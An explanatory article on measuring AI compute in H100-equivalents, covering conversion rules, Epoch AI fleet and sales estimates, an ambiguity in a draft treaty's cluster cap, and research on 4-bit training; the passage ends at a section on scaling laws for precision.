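# Measuring AI compute in H100-equivalents, and why fixed caps in that unit lose their meaning

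## What is an H100-equivalent, and who counts in it?

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of computing power for AI hardware, equal to the rate at which one H100, a processor Nvidia released in 2022, does arithmetic. A faster chip counts as more than one H100e and a slower chip as a fraction of one, so a mixed stock of processors, whether a company's or the world's, can be measured with a single number. Analysts use the unit to estimate how much hardware the big AI developers have, and some proposed international agreements use it to limit the size of computing clusters. A chip's H100e value is a ratio between two figures on specification sheets, not a count of chips, and the sheets list several figures that could be used.

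### Accelerators and their arithmetic

Training an AI model and running it to answer users (inference) both consist mostly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Few of these operations depend on each other's results, so a chip can do many of them at once. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for this work. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first used for computer games. Google designs its own, called the TPU, while Amazon has the Trainium series and Huawei has the Ascend series.

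A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. A total in FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s measures speed. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. If H100s ran constantly at their full 16-bit speed, one would need about 670 years to do that much work, and 100,000 would need about two and a half days. H100e measures speed, so a cap in H100e limits how fast somebody can compute but not for how long.

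A chip's speed depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses to store each number. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits. Shorter formats are less precise, but AI models work surprisingly well with 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, according to a rule of thumb in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI hardware.

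Specification sheets for the H100 include figures of 1,979 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) at 16 bits and 3,958 at 8 bits, but these are sparse rates, which assume that at least two of every four values in a grid are zero, so that the chip can skip them. Training can hardly ever exploit this, as Construction Physics points out, and inference can do so only after the model has been prepared by pruning. Otherwise the chip runs at its dense rate, about half as fast. *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a data page from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists dense rates of 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 at 8 bits for the H100 SXM, the version that serves as the unit. Because 1,979 is both the sparse 16-bit rate and the dense 8-bit rate, confusing the two leads to an error of a factor of two.

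The same chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. Bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read numbers from its memory, and the arithmetic units can work only on numbers that have already been read. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once, and in that time it could do about 24 trillion 16-bit operations. A job that does only a few operations on each number it reads therefore leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. H100e is based only on arithmetic speed, so it doesn't account for differences in memory between chips.

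Large models need more than one chip. H100s come in nodes of eight, joined by links that carry 450 gigabytes per second for each chip and let the eight pool 640 gigabytes of memory. An Ethernet network connects the nodes, and chips that can share a job in this way form a cluster. Performance depends on these links as well as on the chips. Construction Physics estimates that an H100 has the raw arithmetic capacity of 50 to 100 iPhone 16s, but wiring that many phones together would fall far short of an H100's performance. The largest clusters have passed 100,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

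### One chip as the yardstick

The conversion itself is short. Divide a chip's rate by the H100's, multiply by the number of chips, and add up the results for every type of chip in the fleet:

$$\text{H100e} = \sum_i n_i \times \frac{r_i}{r_{\text{H100}}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of chips of type $i$ and $r_i$ is the rate of one such chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of accelerator shipments, uses the peak dense 8-bit rate for $r_i$. Google's TPU v7 does about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so one million TPU v7s count as 2.3 million H100e. For chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses the 16-bit rate. Other analysts use ratios of other figures, which give some chips a different H100e value.

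Operations per second would work just as well in principle, but Epoch AI says it uses a reference chip because few people have a feel for numbers that large. For example, 20 million H100s perform about 4 × 10^22 operations per second. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The unit remains in use even though the H100 had fallen below a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026, according to The Decoder's news report *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

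A plain count of chips would be simpler still, and it misleads badly. Epoch AI estimates sales for each quarter both in chips and in H100e. These are some of its central estimates for the first quarter of 2025, rounded, with the ratio worked out in the last column:

| Chip | Designer | Chips sold | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 362,000 | 54,000 | 0.15 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 425,000 | 286,000 | 0.67 |
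| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 150,000 | 115,000 | 0.77 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 405,000 | 376,000 | 0.93 |
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 329,000 | 329,000 | 1.00 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 521,000 | 1,316,000 | 2.53 |

Nvidia sold more H20s, a model for the Chinese market, than H100s and H200s combined, but the H20s added only a sixth as much computing power. The numbers of Amazon Trainium2 and Nvidia B200 chips were fairly close, but the B200s added more than four times as much computing power, measured in H100-equivalents.

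### Who uses the unit

An early use of the unit was to estimate the size of company fleets. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) cites Epoch AI's ranges for the start of 2024: 150,000 to 600,000 H100e each for Meta and Microsoft, and 400,000 to 1.4 million each for Google and Amazon. The top of each range is about four times the bottom, which reflects how little the companies publish.

Dean's forecast, a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, extends the count to the whole world. He defines the unit through Total Processing Performance (TPP), the measure in US chip export rules, on which an H100 scores about 15,800. He excludes any chip that scores below 4,000, a cutoff he set just below the score of the A100, Nvidia's best chip of 2021. The H20, at 0.15 of an H100, would fall well below that cutoff, so Dean's total would omit more than a million chips that Epoch AI includes,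 though they would have added little to it.

For the developers themselves, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has median estimates of the computing power each was using in December 2025:

- OpenAI: 1.74 million H100e
- Google DeepMind: 1.58 million
- Anthropic: 1.19 million
- Meta Superintelligence Labs: 1.0 million
- SpaceXAI, the former xAI: 615,000

Of these five, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time, which it reported as electrical power (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that OpenAI's new hardware resembled the mix of models Nvidia was selling at the time, allowing for a delay of some months. It uses each model's power draw in a data centre to estimate how many chips that capacity could run, then converts the chips to H100e. The 90% interval for OpenAI runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, and DeepMind's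 from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

Using chips is also different from owning them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) guesses that DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's computing power, with the rest going to cloud customers and other work such as recommendation systems. A statement that a company "has" a certain number of H100e could therefore refer to what it owns or what it uses.

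Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre held 80,000 H100e in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and that the record has doubled about every seven months. The unit is also used in policy. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 in violation of US export controls. Its median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all the computing power in the country. One proposed treaty would set a cap at 16 H100e, the equivalent of two of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 nodes.

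### How many there are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total above 15 million H100e in January 2026. By May, Epoch AI had a newer figure of roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. Most of the difference is one quarter's sales. The article with the newer figure puts the total at about 16 million at the end of September, and the January data for Nvidia stopped on 26 October.

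Epoch AI also estimates that there were about 20 million physical chips in late 2025, a coincidence that can cause confusion. Chips like the H20 and Google's older TPUs each count for much less than one H100e, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 each count for about two and a half, and the two groups currently balance out. As newer chips make up more of the stock, the H100e total will exceed the number of physical chips.

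All these totals count chips sold, some of which may not be running yet because buyers have to install them first. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out accelerators, said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months (by late that year it spoke of weeks). If three months was typical, about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that with a six-month lag the figure drops to about 12 million, two-fifths less than the total sold. There are also two smaller errors. The database undercounts because it covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which Epoch AI believes make up the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, and it overcounts because it does not subtract chips that their owners have retired.

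Nobody keeps a register of the chips sold, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes a different estimation method for each designer. For Nvidia and AMD, the method is to start from revenue, split it among the chip models, and divide each share by an estimated price. Google's total is worked out from the accounts of Broadcom, which handles the physical design and the manufacturing orders for TPUs. Amazon's total is based largely on two data-centre campuses, whose size is known from satellite images and company statements.

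Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ widely. The US Commerce Department put it at 200,000 Ascend chips, while SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. You et al. use a figure close to the higher one because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail, and they arrive at 530,000 H100e. This choice considerably affects estimates of China's computing power but barely changes the world total. Across the whole database, the upper bound of a typical 90% interval is about twice the lower bound.

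The published growth rates differ mainly because they cover different years. In January 2026 Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months. Its October 2026 analysis starts in 2024 and finds growth of about 2.5 times a year, or a doubling every nine months. The earlier analysis includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly six times a year in the rush that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4. The lower rate is the better guide to current growth. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in the sales figures.

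Both rates describe the flow of new computing power per quarter. The stock, meaning everything sold so far, tripled in 2025. Such growth comes partly from more chips and partly from better ones. For example, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while the computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100e.

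In May, Epoch AI expected the world's computing capacity to roughly double or triple again in 2026, which would raise the total sold from 20 million H100e to between 40 and 60 million by the end of the year. In April 2025, Dean had forecast 18 million for the end of 2025, 40 million for the end of 2026 and 100 million for the end of 2027. His counting rule is not quite the same, but the total so far has been slightly above his forecast.

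## How is a chip converted into H100-equivalents?

Analysts convert a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing a figure from its specification sheet by the same figure for the H100. They use the dense 8-bit rate, the dense 16-bit rate, or Total Processing Performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules. These three figures give nearly the same result for most chips sold up to 2024, but for Nvidia's newest chips the largest result can be three times the smallest.

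### Three ratios

Let $r_b$ be a chip's peak dense rate at $b$ bits, in TFLOP/s. The 8-bit rule is then:

$$\text{H100e} = \frac{r_8}{1{,}979}$$

Epoch AI uses this rule for its fleet estimates and accepts 8-bit integers as well as 8-bit floating-point numbers. AMD's MI300X, for example, does 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so it counts as 2,615 / 1,979 = 1.32 H100e.

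Taken literally, Epoch AI's fallback for chips with no 8-bit mode divides the chip's 16-bit rate by the H100's 8-bit rate. A chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits but had no 8-bit mode would then count as half an H100e. This is somewhat reasonable, because such a chip would have to do 8-bit work at its 16-bit speed. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit rate instead would count the same chip as a full H100e.

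The 16-bit rule avoids the problem, because all the chips compared below have a 16-bit mode:

$$\text{H100e} = \frac{r_{16}}{989}$$

For the TPP rule, one multiplies each of the chip's rates by the number of bits, takes the largest product and divides it by the H100's TPP:

$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\max_b \,(b \times r_b)}{15{,}824}$$

If halving the number of bits exactly doubles the rate, then $b \times r_b$ is the same for every format and the three rules give the same result. Their results differ when a designer speeds up one format more than the others.

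### TPP step by step

The official definition of TPP is in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's journal of regulations. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Take the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). The H100 does about 494.5 trillion per second at 16 bits.
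2. Multiply by 2, because data sheets by convention count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. This gives the familiar 989.
3. Multiply by the bit length of the numbers going into the multiplication. If the two differ, the longer one counts, so multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number is an 8-bit operation. The length of the third number, C, has no effect.
4. If the chip has several processing units, add up their results.
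5. If the chip works in several formats, do this for each format and keep the highest TPP.

People who start from a data sheet can mistakenly count the factor of 2 twice. The sheet's TFLOP/s figure already includes it, so doubling the H100's 989 TFLOP/s would give a TPP of over 31,000, twice the right value.

For the H100, the 16-bit rate gives 989 × 16 = 15,824 and the 8-bit rate gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The results differ by about 0.05% because the rates on the specification sheet are rounded. Strictly, the higher value should count, but people usually quote 15,824.

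The last step matters much more for newer chips. The Federal Register specifies that the highest value counts when formats give different values. It also specifies dense rates for chips that can skip zeros, and defines the peak rate as the highest the manufacturer claims in its own literature. TPP therefore depends on published claims about a chip and doesn't require measuring its speed on a real workload.

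Like H100e, TPP can be added up over a shipment. In August 2026, US export rules still required exporters applying for a licence for AI hardware to state the total TPP of all the chips, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. For 1,000 H100s, the total would be about 15.8 million.

### Twelve entries under three rules

Epoch AI takes the rates in its hardware database from manufacturers' data sheets, and SemiAnalysis publishes dense rates for many of the same chips. The table below combines such figures. GB200 and GB300 are B200 and B300 chips in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where they have somewhat higher rates than in ordinary servers. The sign ≈ marks a rate calculated from one of Epoch AI's ratios or from the chip's rate in another format. Rubin is Nvidia's next generation, and its figures are provisional.

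| Chip | Dense rate at 16 / 8 / 4 bits (TFLOP/s) | H100e by 16-bit rate | H100e by 8-bit rate | H100e by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | ≈150 / ≈300 / – | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| A100 | 312 / 624 / – | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Trainium2 | ≈650 / 1,299 / – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Ascend 910C | ≈760 / ≈1,520 / – | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| H100, H200 | 989 / 1,979 / – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MI300X | ≈1,310 / 2,615 / – | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
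| TPU v7 | ≈2,300 / ≈4,600 / – | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| B200 | ≈2,250 / ≈4,500 / 9,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| GB200 | 2,500 / ≈5,000 / ≈10,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B300 | ≈2,250 / ≈4,500 / 13,500 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| GB300 | ≈2,500 / ≈5,000 / 15,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Rubin | ≈4,000 / ≈17,500 / ≈50,000 | 4 | 9 | 13 |

The two rules must agree for any chip whose 16-bit rate is simply half its 8-bit rate, so discrepancies of a few percent might not show up in the table. The A100 is a better test because both of its rates are published figures, and it comes out at 0.32 H100-equivalents under either rule.

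The H200 counts as one H100e because it does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, although it has more memory (141 gigabytes instead of 80) and higher memory bandwidth.

In its analysis of chip prices, Epoch AI uses the rack versions' rates for all chips of the B200's generation, and the 2.53 H100e per B200 in its sales data also matches the rack version. Its figure for B200s in ordinary servers is therefore about 11% higher than SemiAnalysis's rates would give. This difference is small compared with the other uncertainties in a fleet estimate.

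### Where the rules part: the B300 and Rubin

The TPP and 8-bit rules give the same value for the B200, because its 4-bit mode is twice as fast as its 8-bit mode and the product of bits and rate stays the same. They give different values for the B300, because Nvidia raised the 4-bit rate by half and left the other rates about where they were. For the rack version of the B300, the 8-bit mode gives 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 and the 4-bit mode gives 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. TPP takes the higher value, so the chip is worth 60,000 / 15,824 = 3.8 H100e. By the 8-bit rule it is worth 2.5 H100e, no more than the GB200 before it.

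The TPP formula treats a 4-bit operation as worth half an 8-bit one, and whether a GB300 should count as 50% more than a GB200 depends on whether that is right. The choice between TPP and the 8-bit rate already affects published results. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit rate for fleets but TPP in its analysis of chip prices. For late 2025, it finds that a dollar spent on GB300s bought 2.33 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s at their 2025 price, against 1.76 times for GB200s. These numbers imply that a GB300 cost about 13% more than a GB200. The GB300 therefore offers about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200 by TPP, but less by the 8-bit rate, because it costs more and has the same 8-bit speed.

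In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $32 billion on the GB300, out of $60 billion on all 24 chip models in that analysis. So over half the money went to a chip whose H100e value depends on the conversion rule.

All three rules give different values for Rubin. Its 8-bit mode is more than four times as fast as its 16-bit mode, and its 4-bit mode is nearly three times as fast as its 8-bit mode. At the provisional rates, one Rubin is about 4 H100e by the 16-bit rule, 9 by the 8-bit rule and 13 by TPP. These values may change with the final specification, but only a large revision would make the rules agree.

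Dean faced a version of this problem before Rubin existed. He defined H100e by TPP but compared generations of chips by their 16-bit rates. Both methods put the B200 at about 2.5 H100e. For Rubin, he projected 6,000 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, or about 6 H100e. If the provisional rates hold, his projection is 50% higher than the 16-bit result and less than half the TPP result.

### The "or" in a draft treaty

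These differences are manageable for an analyst who picks one rule and states it. A legal limit needs more care, because someone may have to decide whether a particular cluster exceeds it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the treaty with the cap of 16 H100e. The institute wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans until it can proceed safely. The draft treaty would require any cluster above the cap to be in a monitored facility.

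The draft, published in November 2025, defines an H100-equivalent (H100e) as the computing capacity of one H100 SXM, which it gives as "989 TFLOP/s in FP16" (the 16-bit floating-point format) or a TPP of 15,824. The two figures describe the same speed for the H100, but a GB300 converts to 2.5 H100e using the first and 3.8 using the second.

The cap would allow six GB300s in an unmonitored cluster by the 16-bit figure, but only four by TPP. It would allow three or four Rubins by the 16-bit figure (the provisional rate is too rough to determine which) and only one by TPP. An owner would naturally prefer the 16-bit reading and an inspector the TPP reading, and both could cite the text in support.

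Under another clause, the capacity of a cluster "is based on the sum of per-chip TPP", which suggests that TPP is the measure to use. But the same clause again states the limit in both forms, as 15,824 TFLOP/s or a TPP of 253,184. The number 15,824 is both the TPP of one H100 and the combined 16-bit rate, in TFLOP/s, of 16 H100s, so a reader who confused the two would be wrong by a factor of 16.

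The ambiguity matters less for GB300s because the draft also covers any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis lists 278 gigabytes for a GB300, so four chips stay under the memory limit and five exceed it, whichever way one counts their arithmetic. The memory limit doesn't resolve the ambiguity for Rubin, because two Rubin chips would already exceed the cap if measured by TPP.

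The draft has a rule for such conflicts elsewhere. Scher and colleagues measure the size of a training run by either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total number of operations in the format used, "whichever is higher". The definition of an H100-equivalent lacks this phrase. With it, TPP would determine the H100-equivalent count for every chip in the table above. Deleting one of the two figures would also remove the conflict. The draft presents its numbers as best guesses that need further study, and negotiators would presumably study the wording too.

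### Estimating a fleet when the chip mix is secret

All three rules require a list of chips, which most AI developers don't publish. SpaceXAI comes closest to publishing one. According to company statements, its Colossus 1 data centre has 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 of the B200's, which Epoch AI converts to about 276,000 H100e. By October 2025 the company probably had another 110,000 GB200s running at Colossus 2, bringing its total to 554,000 H100e. It is still unclear how much computing power it rented from others and whether part of its next batch of chips was already running at the end of the year.

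Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts from electrical power, a method it explains with an invented example. Suppose a company adds 100 megawatts in a year when H100s made up 60% of Nvidia's sales and A100s 40%, measured by the power the chips need. The company then presumably added 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 of A100s. At 1,500 watts per H100 and 1,000 per A100, including each chip's share of the server's power, that is 40,000 chips of each type. Under any of the three rules, they total about 52,600 H100e.

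Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the assumed mix of chips strongly affects the result. By Epoch AI's estimates of power use, one megawatt can run about 690 H100e of H100s or 1,210 H100e of GB200s. This is why OpenAI's electrical power roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly quadrupled each year.

Other inputs are also uncertain. OpenAI rounds its power figures, so each could be off by up to 50 megawatts. Epoch AI thinks it 90% likely that these figures cover only the computing equipment. If they also include cooling and the rest of the building, the equipment's power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Chips could enter use anywhere from six weeks to six months after they are sold, and a longer delay means fewer of the newest chips in the 2025 fleet.

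Epoch AI combines these uncertainties in a Monte Carlo model. Each input gets a range of possible values, some more likely than others. The model draws one value for each input, calculates the fleet size, and repeats this many times. The median result is the central estimate. The middle 90% of results form the 90% interval, which for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e.

Spending on cloud services gives a second estimate, which partly checks the power method. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals to estimate OpenAI's spending rate at the end of each year, then divides that rate by the going hourly price of one chip. This gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million from the power method. For the end of 2024 it gives 506,000, about a third more than the power method's 384,000,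 so the close match in 2025 may be partly luck. Epoch AI relies on the power method because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity directly, while annual spending has to be converted into a year-end rate.

Anthropic has disclosed less, and its estimate shows how far one can get with indirect evidence. For the end of 2024 only spending is available. Epoch AI reckons that the company was then spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and paying about $1.95 for each H100e-hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the fleet was:

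$$\frac{\$3.58 \text{ billion}}{\$1.95 \times 8{,}760} \approx 209{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

The 90% interval runs from 145,000 to 298,000.

OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Because OpenAI is a competitor and could be biased or mistaken, Epoch AI lets the figure vary between 1.0 and 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Epoch assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips take up about half the power, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and that the other chips average 977, for an overall average of 865. Multiplying this by the central power estimate of 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million.

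The power figure accounts for more of that range than the chip mix does. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% would lower the central estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. Data on Amazon's data centres offer some independent support for the estimate. Epoch AI estimates that two campuses probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium chips, in addition to the Nvidia and Google chips it rented. The spending figures are harder to reconcile with the estimate. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on computing in 2025, but according to the memo it had about 75% as much power. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year or an error in the memo could explain the gap.

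The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs own the chips and use many of them for other things. To estimate what the parents own, Epoch AI divides Nvidia's data-centre revenue among the big buyers using analysts' estimates, and adjusts for the lower prices large customers pay. It then estimates how many of the chips are running and what share the AI lab gets. It puts Google's total at about 5 million H100e, of which 3.4 million are in operation, and DeepMind's share of those at 32% to 67%. Epoch AI admits that this share involves a good deal of guesswork. That uncertainty is the main reason the top of DeepMind's interval is two and a half times the bottom, while for OpenAI the ratio is under two.

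The published intervals cover uncertainty about power, prices, delays and shares, but they are all calculated using the 8-bit rule. The next batch of chips at Colossus 2, 110,000 GB300s that came online by about April 2026, adds 278,000 H100e to the total under the 8-bit rule and 417,000 under TPP.

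## How much is a lower-precision operation worth?

TPP counts a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one and a quarter of a 16-bit one. This is probably too low for training, because developers have trained large models mostly in 4-bit arithmetic with results only slightly worse than those of runs at 8 or 16 bits. However, the actual speedup from 4-bit training is much smaller than the one on specification sheets, so TPP can still rate a chip fairly while undervaluing its 4-bit operations.

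### What a chip gains and loses with fewer bits

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip adds their exponents and multiplies their digits. The multiplying circuit combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for AI training, has eight significant binary digits (64 combinations), a common 8-bit format has four (16 combinations), and the 4-bit format has two (4 combinations). Other parts of the chip shrink less, such as the circuits that add up the products, which still work in 32 bits. Halving the bits therefore tends to double the number of operations per second instead of quadrupling it. It also halves the data the chip has to store and move.

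The drawbacks are a narrower range and coarser rounding. The 4-bit format has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. A 5 becomes 4 or 6, an error of 20%. 100 becomes 6, and 0.1 becomes 0. BF16 can hold numbers up to about 10^38, with a rounding error of at most 0.4%.

Scaling factors make such a coarse format usable. The chip splits a large grid of numbers into small blocks and stores one extra number, the scale, for each block. It divides every number in the block by the scale before rounding, and multiplies by the scale after the calculation. Blocks of tiny numbers and blocks of large ones can then both use the whole range from 0 to 6.

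Nvidia's current chips support two 4-bit formats of this kind, which the company's researchers compare in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). MXFP4, an open standard, has one scale for every 32 numbers, and the scale must be a power of two. NVFP4, Nvidia's own format, has one scale for every 16 numbers, which can fall between powers of two, and a further scale for the whole grid. If the largest number in a block is 10, NVFP4 can use a scale of about 1.67, which turns the 10 into a 6, the top of the range, and so stores it almost exactly. MXFP4 has to use a scale of 2 to keep the 10 within range. This turns it into a 5, which is rounded to 4 or 6 and becomes 8 or 12 when scaled back up. Including the scales, each number takes up 4.25 bits in MXFP4 and 4.5 in NVFP4.

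### Training in 8 and 4 bits

Training in 8 bits is already common. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model of 2024 largely in 8-bit arithmetic. When Nvidia's researchers tested 4-bit training in 2025, they compared it with an 8-bit run that followed DeepSeek's method, with one scale for each 128 × 128 block of weights. (Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts.)

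Nvidia trained 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The usual measure of such a run is the loss, which is how badly the model predicts the next token. For most of the run, the 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher than the 8-bit model's, and at the end it was slightly more than 1.5% higher. The higher loss made little difference to most benchmark scores. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did better on the multilingual tests but scored about three points lower on two coding tests, a gap that Nvidia suspects may be noise.

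This result required several precautions. The researchers left about 16% of the main layers in 16 bits. Before some of the multiplications, they mixed groups of 16 numbers together to spread out unusually large values. They also used random rounding for gradients, the corrections training applies to the weights. Always rounding 2.25 down to 2 would bias the result, so the chip rounds it up to 3 a quarter of the time, which makes the average correct. Removing any of these precautions made the loss worse. When they put every main layer in 4 bits, training diverged, meaning the loss rose instead of falling.

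In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best techniques from several groups and still ran into the same limit. Their 8-billion-parameter model diverged after about 300 billion tokens when every layer was in 4 bits. They also found that short tests can mislead, because the ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

Nvidia has since used 4-bit training for full-size models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one with 120 billion parameters, trained on 25 trillion tokens. By the end of the run, 7% of the parameters had a gradient of exactly zero. In a smaller comparison over 1 trillion tokens, 4-bit training produced about three times as many zero gradients as 16-bit training, probably because it rounded very small values to zero. Switching back to 16 bits brought the number down to normal.

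The largest published example is the 550-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). A complete 16-bit run for comparison would have been very expensive, so Nvidia copied the model at three points, continued training each copy in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens, and compared the losses. This is a weaker test than two separate runs, because most of each copy's training was in 4 bits.

| Model | Training tokens | Comparison | Loss in 4 bits |
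|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters (*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*) | 10 trillion | 8-bit run | just over 1.5% higher |
| 8 billion (Agrusa and colleagues) | 1 trillion | 16-bit run | under 1.2% higher |
| 30 billion (Agrusa and colleagues) | 1 trillion | 16-bit run | under 0.81% higher |
| 550 billion (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*) | 20 trillion | 16-bit continuations | under 0.4% higher on average |

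The 550-billion-parameter run also diverged twice. Nvidia traced the first divergence, after about 8 trillion tokens, to a change outside the 4-bit arithmetic. To save time, the team had begun to sum the gradients of one layer in 16 bits instead of 32, and small contributions were lost to rounding. Going back to 32 bits fixed the problem, so even 16 bits was too imprecise for that sum. Nvidia never found the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to 16 bits didn't fix it, so the team worked around it by lowering the learning rate earlier and ending the run at 20 trillion tokens.

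Nvidia sells the chips with the 4-bit modes, and its employees took part in all four studies. The studies still describe their failures in some detail, and they agree that 4-bit training works for most of a large model but not all of it.

### The speed that training really gets

A GB200's 4-bit rate is four times its 16-bit rate, and a GB300's is six times its 16-bit rate. In practice, the gain is much smaller. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, trained 8-billion-parameter models on up to 160 billion tokens and measured the speed of several methods on the same type of Nvidia chip. Training in 16 bits processed 18,800 tokens per second per chip. Nvidia's standard NVFP4 software processed 27,600 (1.5 times as many), and the fastest of Hu's own programs processed 37,900 (twice as many).

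Much of the shortfall comes from the extra operations needed besides the multiplications. The chip has to find the largest number in each block, work out the scale, pack the 4-bit numbers and arrange them differently for the forward and backward steps of training. Some layers also stay in 16 bits. Hu got the higher speeds by merging many of the extra operations, so less data moved to and from memory.

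The faster methods also tended to lose more accuracy. A version that kept the last four blocks of layers in 16 bits ran 1.44 times as fast as 16-bit training and ended with a loss 0.87% higher. An MXFP4 version ran 1.98 times as fast, and its loss was 2.11% higher.

One of Nvidia's experiments gives a rough idea of what such a gap costs. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the loss was about 1.5% above the 16-bit run with NVFP4 and 2.5% above it with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to catch up with NVFP4. If each percentage point always cost 36% more tokens, the extra training needed to make up a gap of $g$ percentage points would be:

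$$\text{token multiplier} = 1.36^{\,g}$$

For Hu's cautious version this is 1.31, which would reduce the speed gain from 1.44 to about 1.1. For the MXFP4 version it is 1.91, which would cancel nearly all of the gain. These estimates are crude because Hu's runs were much shorter than Nvidia's and used a different model. The penalty is probably smaller for the largest models, since the gap for the 550-billion-parameter model was under 0.4%.

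### What scaling laws add

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many small training runs, that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) adds the number of bits by replacing the true number of parameters, $N$, with a smaller effective number:

$$L = A\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta} + E, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N \cdot f(P)$$

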